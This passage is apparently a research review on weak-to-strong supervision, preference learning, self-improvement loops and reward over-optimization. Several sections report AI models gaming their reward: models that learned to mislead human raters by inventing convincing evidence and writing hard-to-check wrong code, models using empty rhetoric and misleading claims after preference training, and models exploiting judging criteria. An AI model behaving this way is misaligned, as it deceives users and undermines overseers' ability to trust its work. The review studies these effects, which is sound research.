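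The theorem suggests that a student trained on human ratings will tend to lose the raters' complicated, haphazard mistakes and keep their simple ones. A preference for longer answers is a very simple bias, and the reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries learned a stronger preference for length than the raters had.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

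The students described so far learned from labels that were meant to be correct. Preference training uses comparisons, which can help a student even when both answers are worse than its own. For example, a writer who makes two spelling mistakes per essay would get worse by copying an essay with six. But if she learns from many pairs of essays that six mistakes are better than nine, she may conclude that none would be better still.

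Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found this pattern in language models. They took a public set of ranked chatbot answers and kept only those by models weaker than the ones they meant to train. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the preferred answers, its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1. When they instead used direct preference optimization to train it to prefer those answers over even weaker ones, its average rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

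In a further test, the better answer in each pair was the model's own and the worse one came from a smaller model in the same family, so the model was never trained on an answer better than it could already write. Its average rose to 64.3. Reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2.

Geng and colleagues showed the mechanism more clearly in a toy experiment. They counted the bold headings in a smaller Llama model's answers, then trained the model on answers with different numbers of headings.

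| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings over another with 3 | 6.1 |

After learning to prefer three headings over two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, though none of the training answers had more than three. The training pairs showed that more headings were better but not how many were too many, and the constraint built into direct preference optimization evidently didn't prevent the excess. Overshooting does no harm when the goal is fewer spelling mistakes, because they can't fall below zero. Length, confidence and friendliness have no such limit, so a model that learns from a slight preference for any of them could take it well past what the raters wanted.

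### Matching an expensive recipe

Geng and colleagues next tested the method against Tülu 3, a leading open recipe for training chat models. Tülu 3 starts with about 271,000 prompts, collects answers from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters, and uses GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts and starting model, but dropped the strong models and the judge. Instead, they took answers from two small models of one family and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. For the best-performing pair, GPT-4o agreed 80.5% of the time.

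| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair did as well as the full recipe, but one of its models, Qwen 3B, was stronger than the student at competition mathematics. Qwen 3B scored 63.1 on a set of these problems, about twice the student's 31.2, so some of the student's rise to 42.6 may have come from having a better teacher. The pair of Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 0.5B provides clearer evidence, because Qwen 1.5B scored only 66.2 on grade-school mathematics, where the student improved from 76.0 to 79.8.

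A bigger difference in quality between the two answers helped until it reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, where the gains leveled off. Pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both answers in these pairs were much better than the student's own, so training pushed it away from good answers as well as toward them.

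They also prove that the method works for a simple kind of yes-or-no classifier. Such a classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the ideal one. At 36 degrees it is right 80% of the time, and at 90 degrees it is guessing. Training moves the student along a line:

new student = old student + λ × (better teacher − worse teacher)

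where λ grows with the length of training. The better teacher points closer to the ideal, so the difference between the teachers points partly toward the ideal too. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, but in a space with thousands of dimensions these are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors, and small steps in their direction do little damage. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such pairs of teachers to help.

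The improvement can be tiny, however. If all the errors in this example are at right angles to each other, the student peaks at about 80.2%. Training it indefinitely brings it down to about 57%, worse than either teacher. As with the headings, the difference gives the direction to move in but not how far to go.

### Where the difference misleads

Later experiments had mixed results. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that the method also works for step-by-step reasoning, where imitating the same weak model's answers was again harmful. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tested the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. When exactly one of the two answers to a reasoning question was right, the larger model had given it only about two-thirds of the time. In one case, training a stronger model to prefer the answers of a 7-billion-parameter search model to those of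 the 3-billion-parameter version lowered the stronger model's score by 1.3 points.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a more general weakness. When the same two models write every pair, any habit that distinguishes them also predicts which answer is "better". If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, a judge who looks only at bullet points picks the "better" answer 85% of the time:

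accuracy = ½ + ½ × |0.9 − 0.2| = 0.85

The student may then learn little more than how to use bullet points, and more pairs from the same two models won't help. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, data from many models ranked by an AI judge raised a small model's average by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it slightly. Adding more models to the pool recovered part of the gain for most students, even without a judge. It isn't clear why Curci and colleagues' single pairs did so much worse than Geng and colleagues'.

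None of these experiments used human raters. If the results hold for people, raters could compare modest pieces of work that they are able to judge, and a stronger model whose work is already better could improve in the direction their choices indicate. Geng and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to future research.

### Small annotators that beat human labels

Some weak judges are useful because they are cheap. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with as few as 125 million parameters on 30% of a set of human comparisons, had them label the other 70%, and used those labels to train a larger model. Each label counts in proportion to the small model's confidence:

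weight = 2 × (P − ½)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer it prefers. A pair it rates 55 to 45 gets a weight of 0.1, and a pair it rates 95 to 5 gets 0.9.

Training on the small models' weighted labels beat training on all of the human labels in seven of eight comparisons, even though the small models' labels matched the human ones only 63% to 69% of the time. This is probably because each small model is a reward model that pools many people's choices, which removes some of their random errors, and because the weighting discards the model's least reliable labels.

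The comparison is flawed because the models had different baselines. Each model's score was how often another reward model rated its answers above those it gave before preference training. Before that training, each model had already learned to imitate the answers its labelers preferred, so the models trained on human labels may have started at a higher level, with less room to improve. Each result also comes from a single run.

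### When the preferences change

A reward model trained on one group's choices may have to score answers for another group. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to supervise reward models with 8 billion. They trained each reward model on one dataset of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested it on other datasets of the same kind.

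With plain training, students beat their supervisors in 9 of 12 tests on familiar data and in 22 of 24 on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues still describe the students as failing to transfer, but the failure is mostly relative to what the strong model could achieve with human labels. The students fell about 1 point short of that ceiling on familiar data and more than 6 points short on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues estimate that only about 1.2 points of the larger gap came from the weak labels. The rest would have remained even if people had labeled the source data, because the datasets disagree about what makes an answer better.

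These experiments also show how unreliable the PGR can be. One student beat its supervisor by 0.82 percentage points and had a PGR of roughly 1,000%, because the gap to recover was less than a tenth of a point. That gap was the margin by which the strong model trained on human labels had beaten the small supervisor.

A worse problem arises when the supervisor has to label data unlike what it was trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a weak image classifier trained on ordinary photographs to label distorted ones, then trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the stronger model was less accurate than its supervisor. Raters of a fast-improving chatbot may face a similar problem if its answers become unlike anything they are used to judging.

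### New ability or latent ability?

Burns and colleagues think the weak supervisor only needs to elicit what the strong model already knows, and several results support this. For example, their largest models often did about as well after seeing five correctly answered examples in a prompt as after full training on correct labels.

They also found that training a model on weak labels, despite their errors, made the right answers easier to find in its internal activity. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take that activity as input. Probes trained on correct labels were right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after the model had trained on weak labels, not far below the 82% achieved by fully training the model on correct labels.

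*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which answers are checked automatically instead of by raters. The researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong ones. Qwen models still got better at new problems when almost all the answers were wrong, while Llama models tended to learn the wrong answers. Rewards based on mostly wrong answers can hardly teach a model the right method, so the Qwen models had presumably learned it earlier.

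Methods that explicitly rely on latent knowledge can do very well. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 Anthropic project on predicting preferences between chatbot answers, the task that had given Burns and colleagues the most trouble. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. A team of AI agents then reached 97% in five days. One of the agents' methods, which reached 78%, collects the strong model's judgment of each pair before any training and combines it with an estimate of when the weak labels are likely to be wrong.

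The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, which gave them indirect access to the right answers. People supervising a model more capable than themselves would not have that access. When the researchers tried the combining method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

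Latent ability counts toward whether a model exceeds its raters, because the comparison is with its performance after training. If preference training only reveals what the model learned in pretraining, that knowledge limits how far it can surpass its raters. Preference training can also build new skills if the model can practice. In 2017, a simulated robot with no pretraining learned to do backflips from human comparisons.

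### Do small models make human mistakes?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human raters. The first is that a strong student model may copy human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, which makes them very good at predicting what people will say, including their errors, but they have no similar training in predicting a small model's errors. In a side experiment, students did better when their supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

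Second, people can answer most of the language questions in these experiments, and similar questions with correct answers probably appeared in the pretraining text. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to elicit, but one small experiment suggests it is possible. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a newer model pretrained only on unlabeled pictures, and the newer model did far better than AlexNet.

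To test how well small models stand in for human raters, Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise a strong model. The children would make human errors, but a child labeling examples alone has less help than raters in many real projects, who can run a program, look up a drug or compare notes. The contractors who trained CriticGPT, for example, could run code. A small model used in place of a rater has only what it learned in training.

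## Can a model keep improving on its own judgment?

In self-improvement, a model judges its own outputs and trains on those judgments, so no person has to compare the outputs. Its improvement is then limited by how well it can judge. Models have improved this way at conversation, mathematics and logic puzzles. In most experiments, though, the gains stopped after a few rounds unless the training added outside information, such as correct answers or new instructions.

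*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly. It requires only that the process run without continuous human supervision, so the process may include stronger teacher models or automatic checkers. When a model improves under a stronger teacher, we learn little about its own judgment, so it matters where each system gets its verdicts.

### Three conditions

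In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, judges them, and trains to make the answers it approved more likely. The retrained model then starts the next round.

For a round to help, the same three conditions must hold as with any other judge: the answers vary in quality, the judgments tend to favor the better ones, and the retrained model does about as well as the answers it trained on. Song and colleagues, who defined the generation-verification gap, combine these conditions in a simple bound:

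improvement ≥ gap − retraining error

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are right, but 58% of the answers it approves are right, a gap of 8 points. If the model retrained on the approved answers falls 3 points short of them, it is right 55% of the time, an improvement of 5 points.

### From written principles to self-rewarding models

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the answer a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. The chatbot criticized its own answers and rewrote them to follow the principles, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. A language model then compared 182,831 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

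Crowd workers judged the result less harmful than a chatbot trained on human labels, but a change in instructions probably explains part of the difference. The human labels came from an earlier project whose workers had rewarded evasive refusals, while workers in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Replacing the human raters also did not prevent reward over-optimization. When trained for too long, the new chatbot became harsh or added stock words of comfort to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

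Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared training on AI labels with training on human labels, usually with a judge much larger than the model in training. In one experiment on helpful conversation, the judge was the starting model itself. People preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time. A model trained on human labels won 64% of its comparisons on the same task, so self-judgment did about as well.

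The judge didn't have to be very accurate. Even on summary pairs where people had been confident, the smallest judge agreed with their choices only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Yet people preferred the model trained on the small judge's labels to the baseline 68% of the time. With the large judge's labels, the figure was 71%. Fitting a reward model to thousands of labels can average out many of a weak judge's random errors.

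Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, went further by letting the judge change during training. They argued that "to achieve superhuman agents, future models require superhuman feedback", which a fixed reward model based on human preferences might not provide. They first trained Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored them out of 5, and was trained to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. Two rounds of this raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.94% to 20.44%.

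GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and it may have favored the model's answers partly because they had more than doubled in length. Three members of the research team also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. But accuracy fell on tests with known answers, from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on trivia. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows, and expected the gains to level off.

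The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although its training included no further examples of judging. Because the human rankings were treated as correct, this measure can't show that the model's judgment surpassed people's.

Later work focused on the model's role as judge. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that model judges can favor models similar to themselves, and that most self-rewarding methods improve a model's answers more than its judgments. In one extension, the model also evaluates its own judgments. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods had done poorly in mathematics.

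### Where the gains stop

Song and colleagues measured self-improvement against ground truth. They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained, so that later training wouldn't confound the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every prompt and judged each answer once. The researchers then measured how much more accurate the approved answers were than the full set.

On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly all methods of judging, although they solved some of the problems. Larger models gained, and Song and colleagues compared them by the *relative gap*, which is the gain divided by the largest gain possible. A model that goes from 90% to 92% and one that goes from 50% to 60% both have a relative gap of one fifth. When models explained their reasoning before scoring an answer, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The researchers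 suspect that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to it.

A separate test helps explain why this growth isn't faster. A stronger judge produced a larger gap when the model writing the answers stayed the same. But with the same judge, the gap shrank as the writer became stronger, because the mistakes were harder to spot. When a model judges its own answers, the judge and the writer become stronger together, so the two effects partly offset each other.

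The gains also depended heavily on the task. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models, with the size of each in billions of parameters.

| Task | Model | Right before selection | Gain from selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| Trivia questions | 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Small Sudoku puzzles | 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Small Sudoku puzzles | 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

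The trivia result makes sense if a model that doesn't know an answer can't recognize it either. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a finished grid is a standard example of an easy task. Most models couldn't check even four-by-four puzzles well enough to improve. Song and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained many examples of mathematics being checked, but few of Sudoku. Whether a model has learned to judge a task may matter more than how easy the task is to judge in principle.

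The researchers then repeated the whole loop on grade-school mathematics with four Qwen models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for the 72B model as for the 7B one. Part of the early improvement came from learning to present answers in the required format, which is unrelated to judging.

The models' answers also became less varied. The chance of getting at least one right answer in a few attempts rose with each round, but the chance in many attempts fell. Song and colleagues suspect that the models rejected rare correct answers. If a model solves a hard problem in 2 of its 128 attempts and rejects both solutions, training makes its usual wrong answer more likely. Later rounds then have fewer right answers to find, and most of the remaining mistakes are ones the model accepts when it judges its own work.

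Combining several ways of judging helped a little. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three ways of asking for a verdict gave gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points each, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gain of 3.7 points. One model can make partly different mistakes when prompted differently, as different raters on a panel can.

### Judging as a separate skill

If poor judgment stops the loop, training a model to judge better may help. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026). They trained three small Qwen models only to judge whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were right. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models only to solve the problems.

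On six sets of new problems with known answers, the models trained to judge solved about as many as the models trained to solve. The 1.5B models averaged 21.7% when trained to judge and 20.2% when trained to solve, and the 7B models averaged 38.4% and 38.9%. The 7B model trained to judge used about a quarter as much text per problem as the one trained to solve, perhaps because it recognized its mistakes sooner. Training to solve helped judging much less. It raised the 1.5B model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training to judge raised it to 62.3%.

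At the smallest size, the two kinds of training may have tied partly because neither improved the model much. On one set of problems, a majority vote over the 1.5B model's answers scored 52.2% with no extra training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

This experiment also relied on outside feedback. A program compared every solution with a reference answer and rewarded the model when its verdict was correct. The experiment shows that practice at judging can improve solving when the verdicts are checked against an answer key.

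*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, May 2026) compared models' ability to judge whether a statement is correct with their ability to recall the answer. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained models from four families on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, they also lost the ability to recall the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognize them.

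The same pattern appears in large commercial models. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When the question included a score, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

A model can recognize some facts that it can't reliably recall, especially facts that appeared rarely in its training. This qualifies the finding that models gain almost nothing by judging their own trivia answers. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers in their tests. A model's own false answers are usually plausible to it, so they may be harder to reject. Judging also can't help much if the model almost never produces the right answer. The study didn't test self-improvement, so it is unclear how much of this knowledge a model could recover by judging its own answers.

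They also found that models trained on a new answer to an old question gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model judging itself could therefore approve outdated answers along with current ones.

### Harder puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) compared a model's own labels with true ones. It used logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out which from what they say. Every puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

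The model judged each of its answers several times and labeled an answer right only if enough of the verdicts agreed. This removes verdicts that vary by chance, but not mistakes the model makes every time. The table shows the share of puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model solved after different kinds of training. Each two-round version used puzzles with two or three people in the first round and four or five in the second.

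| Labels used in training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Its own, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Its own, both rounds | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Its own, then true labels | 80.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| True labels, both rounds | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Training with its own labels doubled the model's score on the largest puzzles, which it never saw in training, but it still failed about four in five of them. True labels raised the score further, but the model still didn't master these puzzles. Repeating the process on the easiest puzzles brought smaller and smaller gains, with the best overall score rising from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three.

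A larger model came much closer to the results of training with true labels. Qi and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model criticize and revise its wrong answers, then trained it to prefer each corrected version to the draft before it. It then solved 52.8% of the puzzles, compared with 47.5% before training and 53.6% after one round with true labels. The same method did not improve a 1-billion-parameter model, which often changed right answers to wrong ones.

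The gains on ordinary mathematics were also small. After the 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own judgments of more open-ended problems, its score on one standard test rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect the model couldn't reliably tell a sound argument from one that only looked sound.

### Changing the target

Stories have no correct answer to check against, so a model that judges its own may learn to raise its scores without writing better stories. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* when they trained a model on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

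To delay this decline, they keep changing the judging criteria, starting with one and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones split the other half. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares the stories in pairs, and each story's reward under a criterion is the fraction of the other stories it beats. A model that has begun to exploit one criterion therefore soon has to satisfy a new one.

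Motwani and colleagues report that other methods of self-improvement stall or collapse within 50 to 250 steps, while theirs kept improving past 1,000. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The original model was fairly small, with 4 billion parameters, and the annotators didn't compare the stories with any written by people.

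The other evidence, from model judges, was mostly but not entirely consistent. With Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, the trained model won 59% of direct comparisons with the original, but its average rubric score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0. Comparing stories in pairs seems to explain much of the benefit. With GPT-5.2 as judge, a version that used pairs but had all the criteria from the start won 69.6% of its comparisons with the original, while the full method won 73.9%.

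The method also improved the model's score on HealthBench by 14.6%. But the researchers had derived their criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the model was partly trained on the test's scoring criteria. Farrow and colleagues also found that those rubrics miss many serious medical errors.

The longer run of improvement doesn't show that a model can keep improving indefinitely without help, because people wrote the criteria, and each new one added something about good writing that the model's training had not yet emphasized. The researchers mention using 13 criteria. At one every 100 steps, these would last about 1,300 steps, roughly the length of the reported training. Whether the model would have kept improving after the last criterion is unknown.

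### Does self-judgment add information?

Song and colleagues point out that a model learning from its own judgments gets no new information, so it is unrealistic to expect it to improve endlessly. This is the ceiling argument in terms of information, with the model in place of the raters. If the winner of an obscure election can't be inferred from a model's training data, the model can't discover the name by grading its own guesses.

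But a model doesn't always use the information it has. The clues of a Sudoku puzzle determine the solution, so the finished grid adds no information. The largest Qwen-2 model solved only 9% of the puzzles at first, but 26% of the answers it approved were right. Its judgment made the right answers easier to find without adding information about the puzzles.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which the model's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. With β at 1, the exact solution to the preference-training objective squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model starts by giving three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, they become 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and 87%, 11% and 2% after a second. This makes the model much more accurate if the first answer is right, even though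 it has learned nothing new, but less accurate if the second is right.

Researchers call this effect *sharpening*, and Qi and colleagues think it explains most of their results. Training made their model more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but hardly changed its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. So the model had mostly become more reliable at giving answers it could already find. This is still an improvement, since someone who asks a question usually wants one good answer.

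Most of these systems also received some help from outside.

| Study | Help from outside the model | How the researchers measured progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 16 principles and human comparisons for helpfulness | Crowd workers |
| Lee and colleagues, with the same model as judge | A prompt explaining how to rate answers | People |
| Yuan and colleagues | Human-written answers and examples of judging | Mainly GPT-4 |
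| Song and colleagues | A few worked examples in the prompt | Ground truth |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct answers to the training problems | Ground truth |
| Qi and colleagues, own labels only | Unlabeled puzzles and prompts for judging | Ground truth |
| Motwani and colleagues | Written criteria, added one at a time | People and model judges |

None of these studies tested the trained model against the people whose judgments it had replaced. A self-judging model could surpass those people if it judged better than they did, or if it combined knowledge that they held separately. The 2023 experiment on helpful conversation suggests only that training on a model's own judgments can work as well as training on those of ordinary raters.

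A self-improvement loop that stalls may need outside labels only in the last round. In the logic puzzles, a model that used its own labels in the first round and true labels in the second did as well overall as one that used true labels in both.

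## What happens where raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one?

Outside labels can help a model that has stopped improving only if the people who supply them can tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters who can't may judge answers by something else, such as a confident tone, and training then makes the model sound more confident without making it more accurate. The best evidence that raters' competence limits the model's would be experiments in which approval rose but correctness did not, but the best-known experiment of this kind had serious faults.

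### Three minutes to check a story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested preference training on two tasks with known right answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model. In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters picked one of two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

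The researchers hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The people judging reading answers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide. The students had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

These people judged the models before and after training, but their judgments did not supply the reward. In one version of the reading task, the researchers trained the reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. In another, they trained it on people's judgments of similar arguments from an earlier study. For programming there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had usually written only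 two or three simple tests before judging a program.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Reading, judgments of similar arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

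Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. In the middle column, people's verdicts became less accurate than a coin flip. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests that the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the students' tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

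The right answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the questions were within people's ability. The experiment therefore tested what happens when raters are in a hurry. When the researchers rewarded actual instead of apparent correctness in a further run, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

### What the reward model could not see

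Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to extend this work and found problems in its code. They published their results in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not check arguments and could only reward those that sounded right. The model being trained was given only about the first tenth of a typical story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classed 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened version. Correctness therefore had almost no room to rise, however good the raters were. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same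 letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With the reward model based on general human preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The reward rose too, so the model was no longer gaining reward while losing accuracy. The other changes explain part of this result. When the researchers kept those changes but withheld the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

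Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three experiments, and they didn't repeat the tests with people. Their model is right 72% of the time, but it could still argue more persuasively for its wrong answers than it did before training, and nobody has checked. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the result.

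The original researchers replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long sources. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. But a rater who skims a story for three minutes still learns something about it, and a reward model can combine thousands of these slightly informed choices. A reward model that never sees the story can learn almost none of this.

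The measurements of people's verdicts still stand, since Chandna and colleagues didn't dispute them. Those measurements show that when the reward can't detect a model's errors, training can make the errors harder for people to detect too. But they don't establish that this happens in ordinary preference training, where raters and reward models can see the material. The programming result is stronger evidence, because the reward depended partly on correctness. However, that reward came from a program that imitated raters' habits, and other raters might have tested the code more thoroughly.

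### Confident answers

There is more direct evidence that raters mistake confidence for accuracy. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some crowd workers rated the overall quality of each text, while others looked for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take effort to find.

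The researchers then told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing the crowd workers these instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. They also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

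More assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that the preference-trained Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in other ways.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after preference training. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In conversations about products for sale, the model also used empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements more often.

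If most raters share this trust in confident answers, pooling their ratings won't correct it. A model trained on those ratings could then become more confident even on questions where the raters can't tell which answer is right.

### How much training is too much?

A reward model copies its raters' judgment imperfectly, so training can also go wrong where the raters are right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones.

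True quality rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. The gain in true quality, R, closely followed one of two formulas:

picking the best of n answers: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how much each step helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors use up the gain. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) when picking the best of n answers and at d = exp(α/β − 1) in reinforcement learning.

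If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of n answers works best at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers and gives a gain of 1. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the starting model's average answer. In reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the values of α and β.

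Larger reward models delayed the decline, and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than guessing. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the peak in these experiments, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. By their formula, collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more, because k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the gain.

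Random errors alone would probably not have produced this decline. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score still means higher quality on average. If the noise varies as much as quality does, each extra point of score brings an average of half a point of quality. Gao and colleagues think true quality fell mainly because training produced answers unlike any the reward model had learned from, as happened with the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments.

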